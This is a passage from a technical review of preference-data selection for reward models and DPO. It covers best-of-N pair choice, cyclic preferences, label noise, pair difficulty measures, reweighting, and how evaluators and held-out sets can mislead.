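| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.01 | −12.30 | −4.88 | 15.42 | −6.42 |

PILAF had the best objective value in both settings. (The −8.96 should apparently be −8.07, given the reward and KL beside it, but this doesn't change the ranking.) In the iterative setting, it reached the other methods' final rewards with about 40% less training. Human labels would be a harder test, because here the reward model that labelled the pairs also judged the results, and its labels followed the Bradley-Terry model that the theory assumes.

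### Picking two responses from hundreds

Developers often skip human labels and run DPO on pairs made of the responses that a reward model scores highest and lowest, as in West-of-N. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) increased the number of responses per prompt from 5 to 200 and found that the trained models generally failed to improve, and some became worse.

To find a better pair, they took seven responses to each prompt: the highest- and lowest-scoring, and those closest to μ, μ ± σ and μ ± 2σ, where μ is the mean score and σ is the standard deviation. They trained four models on each of the 21 possible pairs. The best rejected response was usually the one at μ − 2σ, paired with a chosen response at μ + 2σ or the maximum. With an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B model, pairing μ + 2σ with μ − 2σ gave a length-corrected win rate of 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2, about three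 points higher than pairing the best response with the worst. Pairing μ + 2σ with μ + σ gave 34.6%.

Wider gaps helped, but only up to a point. Pairs of the best and worst responses had the lowest training loss of the six kinds of pair that Xiao and colleagues tracked, but produced weaker models than pairs with slightly better rejected responses. Xiao and colleagues suspect overfitting. The worst of 200 responses may also have an obvious fault, such as repetition, that the model can learn to avoid without learning much about ordinary differences in quality.

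Their final recipe takes the best of all the samples as the chosen response and the worst of five random samples as the rejected one. They describe the worst of five as a substitute for μ − 2σ, but if the scores are normally distributed, it averages only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. The worst of 200 averages about 2.7. The recipe still worked well with the same Llama model:

| Chosen and rejected responses | Samples per prompt | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
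|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst, from an earlier paper | 5 | 48.2 | 47.5 | 35.2 |
| Best and worst | 400 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 34.5 |
| Best of all and worst of five | 400 | 49.1 | 50.2 | 37.3 |

The recipe clearly beats the usual one at 400 samples. But it scores only one to three points higher than the earlier result from five samples, and it uses 80 times as many responses.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, study how the number of samples, N, affects an explicit reward model. They first analyse a simplified case in which the chosen response is the best of N and the rejected one is a separate random draw. Let F(y) be the share of the model's responses that score no higher than y. When each individual response is rare, the reward that best fits the data is approximately

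r(y) = (N − 1) log F(y) + constant

This orders the responses correctly, but the gaps between them depend on N. For the same two responses, at the 90th and 45th percentiles, the gap is 0.69 when N = 2 and 10.4 when N = 16.

Wide gaps make the order easier to learn because a small error is less likely to reverse it. But as N grows, nearly every comparison involves one of the best responses, and few are between ordinary ones. In a synthetic experiment, larger N was better with few training pairs, while N = 2 did as well or better with 8,192 pairs or more. On UltraFeedback prompts, larger N also helped when pairs were scarce, but small N never did better, even with more pairs. The lack of comparisons between ordinary responses might explain why Xiao and colleagues' best-and-worst pairs did badly, though their experiments used DPO.

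Pukdee and colleagues conclude that developers should use a large N when labels are scarce. On UltraFeedback, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2. They estimate that finding the best of 16 responses takes about log₂ N comparisons, or four, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament. The tournament takes 15 comparisons, because every response but the winner has to lose once. The smaller dataset would then need 30,720 comparisons and the larger one only 8,192. The advice therefore makes sense only if people can pick the best of many responses at a glance, as they might with images.

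The model that generates the responses matters too. The learned gap in reward between two responses grows with the share of other responses that fall between them in quality. For safety data, Pukdee and colleagues predicted that adding low-scoring responses would help the reward model separate harmful responses from acceptable ones. In their experiment, adding low-scoring responses raised accuracy, while adding high-scoring ones lowered it.

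### When the choice of pairs changes the ranking

In best-of-N data, the sampling scheme changes only the gaps between scores, but with real preferences it can also change their order. If preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, a single set of scores gives the right probability for every pair, and with enough labels the reward model will learn those scores from any selection of pairs that links all the responses. If preferences don't fit the model, no single set of scores is right for every pair, and the pairs that appear most often have the most influence on the scores the reward model learns.

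Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) prove in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that the learned reward depends on the policy that generated the responses, even with unlimited data. A reward model scores one response at a time, so the score reflects how that response compares with the others in the training data.

They also describe a population whose preferences among three responses, A, B and C, form a cycle. People prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two-thirds of the time. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A. Combining the preferences of different groups can produce such a cycle even if nobody's own preferences are cyclic.

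Suppose the policy writes B 80% of the time and A and C 10% each, and the developer collects comparisons between pairs of its responses. A–B and B–C then each appear eight times as often as C–A. Minimising the Bradley-Terry loss on these comparisons gives A a score of 0.48, B a score of 0 and C a score of −0.48. The reward model predicts that people prefer A to C 72% of the time, when they actually do so 33% of the time. Changing only the policy gives these results:

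| What the policy writes | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Learned ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each response equally often | 0 | 0 | 0 | Three-way tie |
| B 80% of the time | 0.48 | 0 | −0.48 | A, B, C |
| C 80% of the time | −0.48 | 0.48 | 0 | B, C, A |
| A 80% of the time | 0 | −0.48 | 0.48 | C, A, B |

The reward model always gives the highest score to the response that beats the policy's usual one. A developer who starts with a policy that mostly writes B would therefore train it to write A. The reward model would then score C highest after a new round of comparisons and B highest after the next, and collecting more labels wouldn't stop this cycle.

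Every method in this section changes which pairs the reward model is trained on, so each could lead to a different ranking when preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model. Most of the experiments couldn't have shown this, because Shen, Feng, Xiao, Pukdee and their colleagues all used reward models to label or rank the responses, and a reward model's scores can't form a cycle.

Munos and colleagues propose replacing the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts which one people would prefer. This model can represent the cycle, and with enough data its prediction for a pair doesn't depend on how often the pair appears. They then train the policy towards a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats on average. In this example, that policy produces each of the three responses a third of the time.

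## Why studies of hard pairs disagree

Qi and colleagues trained better models on the hardest tenth of a dataset than on a random tenth. Gao and colleagues trained better models after discarding the hardest half. Earlier, in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had split a dataset into tenths by difficulty and trained an explicit reward model on each. Their best results came from tenths between the easiest and the hardest.

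The experiments differ in almost everything that could affect the outcome. In the table, B stands for billions of parameters.

| Study | Measure of difficulty | Who measures it | Model trained | Share kept | Compared with | Evaluator | Better pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Signed implicit gap | Two existing 8B models | Reward model, 2B | Hardest 10% | Random 10%, all pairs | RewardBench | Hard |
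| Qi and colleagues | Signed implicit gap | Two existing 8B models | DPO, 8B | Hardest 10% | Random 10%, all pairs | GPT-4o | Hard |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Absolute reward gap | The reward model in training | Reward model, under 1B | All, plus paraphrases of near-ties | Evenly spread paraphrases | Held-out pairs, 3B judge | Near-ties, narrowly |
| Gao and colleagues | Held-out loss | Six DPO models trained on the same data | DPO, 7–9B | Easiest 50–60% | All pairs | ArmoRM, GPT-4-Turbo | Easy |
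| Pang and colleagues | Gap between ratings | Language models that rated the dataset | DPO, 8B | 5,000 pairs per level | Easy, medium and hard levels | GPT-4.1 | Easy |
| Diwan and colleagues | Log-probability difference per token | The reference model | DPO, 7–8B | Clearest 31–70% | All pairs | GPT-4 | Clear |
| Wibisono and colleagues | Reward gap | An oracle reward model | Reward models, DPO, GRPO | Easiest 20% | Harder pairs, all pairs | – | Easy |
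| Wang and colleagues | Mean reward gap | Ten reward models trained on the same data | Reward models | Each tenth separately | The other tenths | Held-out pairs | Clear, but not the clearest |

No two teams measure difficulty in the same way, so that is the first thing to check.

### Different measures select different pairs

Suppose five pairs have gaps of −4, −1, 0.2, 2 and 5, and only two can be kept. Qi and colleagues rank by the signed gap, so they would keep the pairs at −4 and −1. MARS ranks by the absolute gap, so it would keep the pairs at 0.2 and −1. The pair at −4, whose label the scoring models' scores contradict most strongly, would then rank second to last.

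The theoretical argument of Qi and colleagues assumes that no gap is negative, so if more than a tenth of a dataset has negative gaps, the argument applies to none of the pairs they select. This could easily happen, because Wang and colleagues found negative mean gaps on about a quarter of the pairs in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, even though their reward models had trained on those pairs. Qi and colleagues report that their method selects responses about 7% longer than average, but they don't report how many of the selected gaps are negative.

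Wrong labels among the very hardest pairs may explain why their reward model did so badly when trained on only the hardest 5% of SHP. Its accuracy was 0.68 on chat and 0.62 on safety, compared with 0.81 on both when trained on the hardest 10%. Accuracy on reasoning barely changed, but it was already close to chance.

Different measures also identify different pairs as hard. Gao and colleagues found that response length, ArmoRM's reward gap and the gap between GPT-4's ratings all predict held-out loss poorly. Pang and colleagues use a rating gap of this kind, so although both teams favour easy pairs, they would often disagree about which pairs are easy.

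Qi and colleagues conclude the opposite, that pairs which are hard for one model are generally hard for all, because replacing the scoring models hardly changed the accuracy of the resulting reward models. However, they did not compare the lists of selected pairs, and every set of scoring models computed the same kind of gap.

Huang, Wu and colleagues report in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for LLM Alignment?* that explicit and implicit gaps often give contradictory judgements of the same data. They combine the two into a measure of how much the language model still has to learn. If a reward model gives a pair a gap of 3 and the language model's implicit gap is only 0.5, the language model has a lot left to learn. If the gaps are 0.6 and 0.5, it has very little left to learn, although the pair is equally hard by the implicit gap.

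*Less is More* combines the same two gaps but favours pairs with a wide implicit gap. Huang, Wu and colleagues count a wide implicit gap against a pair because they take it to mean that the model has already learned the pair. A developer could therefore use the same two gaps to justify either keeping or dropping a pair.

### How many apparent mistakes are label errors

A negative gap means that the model and the label disagree, and either could be wrong. Suppose that 20% of the labels are wrong, and that a model picks the better response 85% of the time, independently of whether the label is right. They disagree in two cases:

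- The label is wrong and the model is right: 0.20 × 0.85 = 17% of all pairs.
- The label is right and the model is wrong: 0.80 × 0.15 = 12% of all pairs.

They therefore disagree on 29% of pairs, and about 59% of those (17/29) are mislabelled. Training only on these pairs would teach the model the wrong preference more often than the right one.

With 20% of the labels still wrong, the result depends on the model's accuracy as follows:

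| Model's accuracy | Pairs on which model and label disagree | Mislabelled share of those pairs | Mislabelled share of the other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 38% | 37% | 10% |
| 85% | 29% | 59% | 4% |
| 95% | 23% | 83% | 1% |

If the scoring model is right more often than the labels are, most of the pairs on which they disagree are mislabelled. This is a problem for methods that rank by the signed gap. Qi and colleagues correctly warn that a poorly aligned scoring model could lead to bad selections, but on noisy data a very accurate one would put even more label errors at the top of the list.

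On clean data the same method can work well. If 5% of the labels are wrong and the model is right 75% of the time, only 14% of the pairs where the model and label disagree are mislabelled. The rest are mistakes by the model. The same selection rule could therefore find useful corrections in a carefully built dataset and mostly labelling errors in a careless one.

The independence assumption is unrealistic, because labellers and models probably both make more mistakes on subtle pairs. But relaxing it doesn't fix the selection in the first example. If the labeller and the model are both wrong on 8% of pairs, instead of the 3% that independence implies, they disagree on only 19% of pairs, and the mislabelled share of those rises to 63%.

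### What ten reward models found in HH-RLHF

Wang and colleagues looked for label errors in real data. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the pairs in a different random order, and averaged the ten reward gaps for each pair to get what they call its preference strength. One pair about how to study for a test scored −5.86, meaning that the models on average preferred the rejected response. The chosen response opened with "That's a tough one", so the label may be wrong. A pair whose responses were nearly identical questions about a running routine scored 0.003. A pair in which the chosen response refused to give out a singer's home address and the rejected one provided it scored 9.16.

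They then had GPT-4 label a separate validation set and sorted those pairs by preference strength into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with the original labels on 16% of pairs in the lowest group, 54% of pairs with a strength near zero, and 96% of pairs in the highest group. GPT-4 makes mistakes too, but it hadn't trained on these labels, so its agreement with the ten reward models is good evidence that many of the negative gaps come from wrong labels.

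Next, they trained a new reward model on each tenth of the training data:

| Pairs, from lowest to highest preference strength | Accuracy on held-out pairs |
|---|---|
| Lowest 20% | Worse than chance |
| Next 20% | About 50% |
| Remaining 60% | Well above chance |

A model that does worse than chance has learned something, but in the wrong direction. When the team flipped the labels of the lowest 20% and retrained, accuracy improved.

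The strongest tenth of pairs wasn't the best to train on. Training loss on those pairs fell quickly to zero while loss on held-out pairs rose, which Wang and colleagues attributed to the model learning superficial patterns. Label smoothing, which trains the model towards a probability somewhat below 100%, reduced the problem. This result supports leaving out the hardest pairs, but not training on only the easiest ones.

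Some of the "incorrect" labels may also record a minority preference. HH-RLHF contains pairs chosen for helpfulness and pairs chosen for harmlessness, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the two aims conflict. A labeller who preferred a helpful answer to a risky question may have followed the instructions, but reward models that learned mostly from refusals would give the pair a negative gap. Testing on held-out pairs from the same dataset also favours the majority preference.

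Information about how people made their choices could help here, because it doesn't come from a model's scores. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) estimates preference strength from response times or from agreement between labellers. If a labeller takes 1.2 seconds over one pair and 2.3 seconds over another, the method trains the reward model to give the first pair a wider score gap. It compares times only within groups of similar choices, such as those made by one labeller, because some people read faster than others. In simulations, it matched ordinary Bradley-Terry training with 61% to 83% of the data. A developer could use the same information to distinguish a pair the labeller hesitated over from one they labelled quickly but the reward model ranks the other way.

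### What flipping labels can show

Gao and colleagues argue that label errors are not the main reason hard pairs do damage, because flipping the labels of the hardest 40% of Argilla-7k didn't help.

But flipping also makes the correct labels wrong. If a share q of the labels in a set are wrong, flipping every label leaves a share 1 − q wrong, so at q = 0.5 the error rate stays the same. Half the labels in the hardest 40% of a dataset, and so at least a fifth of all its labels, could therefore be wrong without the test finding any improvement.

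Mixing mislabelled pairs with correctly labelled ones makes such a result more likely. Suppose that 84% of the labels are wrong in the hardest tenth, 60% in the next tenth and 25% in the two tenths after that. These numbers are invented, but they follow the examples printed by Gao and colleagues, where the hardest pairs look mislabelled and those near the cut-off have correct labels. Flipping all these labels would raise the average error rate from 48.5% to 51.5%, while flipping only the hardest fifth would cut it to 26.5%. This also explains how Wang and colleagues could improve their reward models by flipping labels, because they flipped half as large a share and most of those labels were probably wrong.

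Gao and colleagues offer a second test on UltraFeedback, which contains known labelling errors. They used ArmoRM to find and flip wrong labels, then trained with ordinary DPO. This raised the length-corrected win rate by only 0.3 points with Mistral and 0.9 with Llama, far less than Selective DPO did. Label smoothing, which treated each label as 60% likely to be right, changed the win rate by half a point or less.

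These small gains don't rule out label errors either. In the example with 20% wrong labels and an 85% accurate model, flipping every label the model disagrees with leaves the dataset with the model's own labels, 15% of which are wrong. Dropping those pairs instead keeps 71% of the dataset, with only 4% of the remaining labels wrong. Dropping suspect pairs could therefore work much better than flipping their labels, even if label errors were the only problem.

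Easier pairs still gave better results when Wibisono and colleagues used an oracle, which is the best evidence that labelling errors aren't the whole problem. But if the oracle also chose the labels, the hardest pairs in that experiment were near-ties, so the result doesn't directly apply to pairs that people have labelled correctly but a model ranks in the wrong order by a wide margin.

### Weighting pairs by how reliable the label is

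Dropping a pair discards a label that may be right, and flipping it assumes the label is wrong. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, instead learn a weight for each pair during DPO.

Let η be the true probability that people prefer response A to response B. With clean labels, the DPO loss is lowest when the implicit reward gap is log(η / (1 − η)). If labellers reverse a share ε of the labels at random, the probability that the label favours A becomes

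q = (1 − ε)η + ε(1 − η)

and the model learns a gap of log(q / (1 − q)) instead. Now give a pair the weight g⁺ if its label favours A and g⁻ if it favours B. The best gap becomes

log(q / (1 − q)) + log(g⁺ / g⁻)

so the right ratio of weights cancels the effect of the noise. In the earlier example, where reversing a fifth of the labels shrank a gap of 3 to 1.2, a label that favours A would need about six times the weight of one that favours B to restore the gap.

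For an exact tie, η and q are both 0.5, and no correction is needed. Random label errors therefore distort the learned gap most when the preference is clear.

In practice, nobody knows η or ε. Qu and colleagues train a small network to set the weight from the sum of the two implicit rewards and the gap between them. An outer loop adjusts this network, as in the bilevel methods of the earlier section, but uses no clean target pairs. Instead, it translates each prompt from English to Chinese and back, then penalises the model if its preference between the two responses changes. To save compute, the method estimates the outer gradient by moving the parameters slightly in both directions and comparing the results.

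Qu and colleagues tested the method on summaries and on Anthropic's dialogue data after flipping labels at random. They report gains over several versions of DPO, clearest at medium and high noise rates.

Their theorem, however, assumes that the outer loop has clean preferences. The practical method uses consistency instead, which is a weak substitute because a model that always prefers the longer response will pass the translation test perfectly. When Driss and colleagues' learned weights fell for bot votes, the outer loop had real votes to learn from. Random flips are also easier to correct than a bias that labellers share, so the results may not carry over to ordinary human data.

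### Model size

Gao et al. and Wibisono et al. both find that small models gain the most from easy pairs. But model size can't be the main cause of the split between studies, because the smallest models in the table are the reward models in the Qi and Bhattacharjee studies, and both studies got better results with hard pairs.

Label errors could also explain why the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% to 81% with model size. Gao and colleagues attribute this trend to capacity. Each model size seems to have had its own difficulty ranking, and larger models should rank pairs with fewer mistakes. In the table of invented accuracies above, the share of pairs on which model and label agree rises from 62% to 71% to 77% as the model improves. A developer who kept only those pairs would keep more data with a larger model, even if every model could learn every correctly labelled pair.

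Those numbers are close by coincidence. The explanation is probably incomplete, because Wibisono and colleagues also found the largest benefit with small models when they used an oracle. Repeating the experiment on carefully relabelled data would show how much of the trend remains.

### Data budget and baseline

Two experiments in the table are similar enough to compare directly. Both used DPO to train 8-billion-parameter Llama models on UltraFeedback. Qi and colleagues used about 6,100 pairs and found that training on hard pairs worked better than training on random ones. Pang and colleagues divided the dataset into three difficulty levels by rating gap, drew 5,000 pairs from each, and found that win rates fell from the easy level to the hard one, with and without a correction for length.

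The budgets are so similar that the number of pairs is unlikely to explain the difference. The difficulty measures are a more likely explanation. A rating gap is never negative, so the hardest pairs for Pang and colleagues are those with nearly equal ratings, while the hardest pairs for Qi and colleagues include some that their scoring models rank backwards. The language models also started from different checkpoints.

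The two results may not conflict. Qi and colleagues compared hard pairs with random ones, and Pang and colleagues compared them with easy ones. Training on the hardest tenth could work better than training on a random tenth and still work worse than training on the easiest tenth. Qi and colleagues didn't train on the easiest tenth, the pairs with the widest gaps. Adding that baseline would take one more training run per dataset.

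The budget probably matters more when researchers compare a subset with the full dataset. On SHP, the accuracy of Qi and colleagues' reward model stayed between 0.698 and 0.711 whether they kept the hardest 10% of the pairs or all 385,000, so most of the dataset was surplus. Argilla-7k has only about 7,000 pairs, so a developer who discards 40% of them may lose the only examples of a skill. A method tuned on one of these datasets could easily do badly on the other.

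### The evaluator

Gao and colleagues compared Selective DPO with ordinary DPO using GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, and Pang and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-4.1. The table gives Selective DPO's gain over ordinary DPO in percentage points.

| Model | Benchmark | Gain, Gao and colleagues | Gain, Pang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | AlpacaEval 2, raw | 16.4 | 0.8 |
| Mistral 7B | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | 12.0 | −1.2 |
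| Mistral 7B | Arena-Hard | 6.6 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | AlpacaEval 2, raw | 9.8 | 13.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | 6.7 | −0.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | Arena-Hard | 8.2 | 0.1 |

Only one of the six gains remains, and it disappears after the length correction. The judge may not be the only reason, because Pang and colleagues trained their own Selective DPO models using the difficulty scores Gao and colleagues published.

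The scores for ordinary DPO give a cleaner comparison because both teams appear to have used the same published models. Llama's length-corrected win rate was 18.2% in one study and 9.4% in the other, and Mistral's was 15.1% and 5.1%. Changing the judge, perhaps along with small differences in how the teams generated the responses, can apparently change a score more than most selection methods do. Comparing win rates across papers is therefore nearly meaningless unless the judge is the same.

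The choice of test labels can also affect which method looks best. Wang and colleagues evaluated their reward models on the original validation labels, on GPT-4's labels, and on the pairs where the two agreed. On the original labels, ordinary training beat the methods that flipped or softened suspect labels. On the other two sets, the accuracy of ordinary training fluctuated a lot, and the methods that corrected labels did better overall. If the test set contains the same labelling errors as the training set, a reward model scores higher by reproducing them. A researcher who tested only on the original labels could conclude that every pair was worth keeping.

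### An experiment to separate the causes

One experiment could vary all of these factors. Ten people might independently label each of 20,000 pairs. The researchers would make two versions of the dataset, one with a single randomly chosen label per pair and one with the majority label. They would then use the single labels to score every pair by external reward gap, implicit reward gap and held-out loss.

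For each measure, the experiment would use three groups of 4,000 pairs: those the scorer ranks most clearly against the label, those closest to a tie, and those it ranks most clearly in line with the label. A random group of the same size would serve as the baseline. The groups have to stay the same when labels are corrected. Otherwise a corrected label would move a pair from one group to another, and the experiment would no longer show the effect of the correction.

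The researchers would train a small and a large model on each group, both as explicit reward models and with DPO, and repeat the runs with only 1,000 pairs per group. They would evaluate the models using held-out pairs with majority labels, direct comparisons by people, and two judge models not used to score the data.

| Possible cause | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Measure of difficulty | Hard pairs help under one measure and hurt under another, with the same labels |
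| Label errors | Pairs ranked against the label hurt with single labels and help with majority labels |
| Model size | Hard pairs with majority labels hurt the small model and help the large one |
| Data budget | The best group changes between 1,000 and 4,000 pairs |
| Evaluator | The best group changes with the judge or the test labels |

With three random seeds, the full design needs 480 training runs. A first version with one measure, explicit reward models only and 4,000 pairs per group would need 48, and could still separate the effects of label errors from those of model size. The 200,000 human labels would probably be the most expensive part. They would also identify the pairs on which people split five to five. Those pairs have no majority label to restore, so researchers would need to analyse them separately from labelling mistakes.

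## What goes wrong when the selection signal is weak

A developer who can't predict whether hard pairs will help can try several selections and keep the one that scores best on held-out pairs. This works only if that score is a good guide to the reward model's quality. If it isn't, the search will also find selections that score well by luck or because of some quirk in the held-out pairs.

Some of these failures are better supported than others. Sampling error follows from basic statistics, and experiments with reward models have shown that accuracy on preference pairs can be misleading. The clearest demonstration of a selector learning a shortcut comes from fine-tuning data for language models, not from preference pairs. The claim that a reward model can get stuck when its own scores are used to decide which examples are hard is mostly an inference.

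### Sampling error and the lucky winner

If a reward model ranks 70% of all pairs correctly, its measured accuracy on n held-out pairs has a standard error of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / n)

This is 4.6 percentage points for 100 pairs and 0.6 points for the 6,796 STEM pairs that Driss and colleagues used to learn weights in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*.

Testing many reward models and keeping the one with the highest score biases that score upward. With 50 equally good models and independent errors, the top score is on average about 2.25 standard errors too high. If the models' true accuracy is 70%, the winner would appear to be about 80% accurate on 100 pairs and about 71% accurate on 6,796 pairs.

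In practice the errors are far from independent, because the developer tests every candidate on the same pairs. If those pairs happen to be easy, all the scores rise together and the ranking stays the same. Only the pairs that one candidate gets right and another gets wrong affect the choice. Two unrelated models with 70% accuracy would disagree on 42% of pairs, but reward models trained on overlapping data make many of the same mistakes. If any two of them disagree on only 10% of pairs, the winner's expected advantage from luck falls from ten points to about five. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) finds this kind of similarity among image classifiers and uses it to explain why popular benchmarks stayed informative after years of reuse.

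Testing the winner on pairs that weren't used to choose it shows whether luck still inflates its score. If it scores 75% on the validation set and 70% on the test set, the apparent gain was probably luck. But the test set has to be large enough to detect a real gain. When two models differ on 10% of pairs, it takes about 4,000 test pairs for a one-point gain to equal two standard errors.

Driss and colleagues learned weights on one set, used a second set of 100 pairs to decide when to stop training, and reported the loss on a third. With only 100 pairs, they may sometimes have stopped at the wrong point, but that can't make the reported loss look better than it is. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, chose their cut-offs on benchmarks that they also used to report results, as did Diwan and colleagues.

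The test set loses its value if the developer keeps reusing it. For k candidates fixed in advance, the error grows roughly as √(log k / n). A developer who uses earlier scores to build later candidates can create a bias of up to about √(k/n), which for 50 candidates is 3.6 times as large, ignoring constants. This worst case seems to be rare in image classification. According to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019), researchers have probably queried one test set of 50,000 images thousands of times, yet the best models still did well on newly collected images. Having many classes helps. A preference label has only two possible values, and a validation set may have only a few hundred pairs, so developers of reward models should expect less protection against this overfitting.

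Learning weights uses the validation set more intensively than any person could, because every outer step follows the derivative of the validation loss. This is how individual weights overfit the 3,000 Expert pairs. Qu and colleagues proved that learned weights can undo label noise, but their proof doesn't cover this problem because it assumes unlimited data.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives an algorithm for checking many adaptively chosen hypotheses against one holdout set while provably avoiding overfitting. The algorithm draws on differential privacy, which limits how much any answer can depend on a single example. A developer with enough labels can instead set some aside and use them only once.

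### Length as a shortcut

Adding validation pairs reduces sampling error but doesn't correct a selection that favours the wrong feature. When Driss and colleagues trained reward models on only the highest-scoring tenth of the Arena votes, that feature may have been response length.

In the appendix audit, the selected votes were skewed towards shorter responses, although the main text describes them as skewed towards longer ones. The shorter response won more often than in the full set, where it won 40% of the time. Counting words instead of characters gave the same pattern. The skew almost disappeared when the methods kept 90% of the votes.

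A rough calculation shows how much damage length could do by itself. If a reward model learned nothing except how often the shorter response won in its training data, and the shorter response won 40% of the test pairs, its test loss would be:

| Selection method | Shorter response chosen, selected tenth | Expected loss from length alone | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 80.6% | 1.07 | 1.74 |
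| Influence functions | 57.2% | 0.73 | 1.76 |
| TRAK | 45.3% | 0.68 | 1.02 |

A coin toss gives a log loss of 0.69. Length could therefore explain much of TracIn's failure but almost none of the other two failures. Overconfidence from repeating the selected pairs may explain some of the rest.

The experiment shows a length skew and a rise in loss, but Driss and colleagues acknowledge that they only infer the link between the two. To test it, a developer could rebalance the selected tenth so that the shorter response wins 40% of the time, then retrain. If the loss hardly changes, length wasn't the cause. An easier precaution is to compare the length, subject and source of the selected pairs with those of the full dataset before training.

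Shortcuts can also come from the form of the labels. Li, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *One Model to Critique Them All*, first trained a reward model to predict a numerical score for a language model's use of software tools. They report that the reward model learned to imitate the distribution of scores in the training set and did poorly on unfamiliar tasks. They give no figures for this preliminary experiment, but they switched to training on comparisons between two responses because of it.

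### Selectors that get worse with training

A selector can be a neural network that takes an example as input and predicts its weight. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that poorly calibrated weights can destabilise training or overemphasise a narrow signal. Du, Li and Yang (2026), in *Scalable, Transferable Meta-network for Data Selection Requires a Different Loss*, produced both problems in controlled experiments. They used fine-tuning data, so the results don't directly concern reward models.

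They start from ScaleBiO, an earlier method for weighting such data. It compares a language model trained only on the training set with one also trained on the validation set. An example's value, Δ, is its loss under the first model minus its loss under the second, much like LossDiff and reducible holdout loss. The selector then maximises the weighted average

Σ wᵢΔᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Because the weights are normalized, an example gains weight only if its value is above the current weighted average, and that average rises as the best examples gain weight. Suppose three examples with values 3, 2 and 0 start with equal weights. The average is 1.67, so the second example gains weight. Once the first example holds 80% of the weight and the second 15%, the average is 2.7 and the second starts to lose weight, although its value hasn't changed. If the values stay fixed and each example has its own weight,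 nearly all the weight ends up on one example.

To test how a weak selection signal affects a selector network, Du and colleagues mixed two school mathematics problems with every unsafe example. They took the third of the examples that the selector weighted lowest as its prediction of which were unsafe. The accuracy of this prediction rose at first, then fell to about 60% with further training, even on examples the selector had trained on.

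They then planted a feature that helped to separate safe from unsafe examples in the training data and reversed it in new data. In the version with the stronger shortcut, accuracy changed as follows:

| Training method | Seen data, early | New data, early | Seen data, late | New data, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleBiO | 93.4 | 78.8 | 76.0 | 32.4 |
| Same objective, fixed language models | 98.0 | 72.4 | 84.7 | 46.3 |
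| TESS | 98.8 | 79.4 | 99.6 | 85.0 |

"Early" and "late" mean 20% and 80% of the way through training. If accuracy means the share of the lowest-weighted third of examples that is unsafe, a random ranking would score about 33%, so ScaleBiO's selector ended up no better than chance on new data.

Du and colleagues propose TESS, which first trains both language models and freezes them, then trains the selector to predict each example's value by minimising the squared error. The examples no longer compete for a share of the total weight. Unlike with the old objective, the pull towards an easy feature also fades once the selector has fitted it, which leaves room to learn harder features. They prove this only for a one-layer selector with two features, but the experiment with a full network is consistent with the proof.

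A selector network can also reduce noise in the values. The team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the 1,000 examples each method ranked as most harmful, then measured how often the fine-tuned model complied with harmful requests. A higher rate means the method had found more harmful examples. The rate averaged 59% with TESS and 41% when ranking directly by Δ. The team suggests that the network learns patterns shared by many examples and so averages out errors in individual values. That would be useful for preference pairs, whose individual labels are noisy.

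The argument about competing weights doesn't directly apply to Driss and colleagues' reward models, because their training loss isn't divided by the total weight. Their selectors could still learn shortcuts. A developer can test for shortcuts by planting a harmless feature, such as a fixed closing phrase, in some of the preferred responses, then testing the selector on pairs where the rejected response has it. The developer can also plot the distribution of weights during training and check whether the selector still separates known good pairs from known bad ones.

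### High accuracy, poor selection across prompts

Even a large, clean validation set can test the wrong skill. Pair accuracy measures how often a reward model correctly ranks two responses to the same prompt, but developers also use reward models to filter datasets, which requires comparing responses to different prompts.

A reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly and still misorder responses to different prompts. For example, people might rate two responses to one prompt 4 and 3, and two responses to another prompt 2 and 1. If the model scores the first pair 1.0 and 0.5 and the second pair 3.0 and 2.5, its pair accuracy is 100%, but a developer who keeps the top half of the responses by score will keep the two worst. Adding a constant to every score for one prompt changes neither pair accuracy nor the Bradley-Terry loss, so ordinary training and validation don't correct the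 error.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski show in *Poolwise* (2026) that this happens in real reward models. They trained models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on HelpSteer, where people rated each response's helpfulness from 0 to 4. One version learned only the differences between responses to the same prompt, while another also learned each prompt's average rating. They used each model to select the top 30% of responses to 1,123 new prompts.

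| Model size | Training target | Pair accuracy | Gain in average rating of selected responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Differences only | 74.2% | – |
| 0.6 billion | Differences and prompt averages | 73.4% | 0.095 |
| 1.7 billion | Differences only | 76.1% | – |
| 1.7 billion | Differences and prompt averages | 75.3% | 0.118 |

A developer who chose by pair accuracy would have picked the worse filter at both sizes. The gains are small on a five-point scale, but they appeared with every random seed. They disappeared when the team gave the model the averages of the wrong prompts, so the gains depended on the information in the averages, not just on the extra term in the loss.

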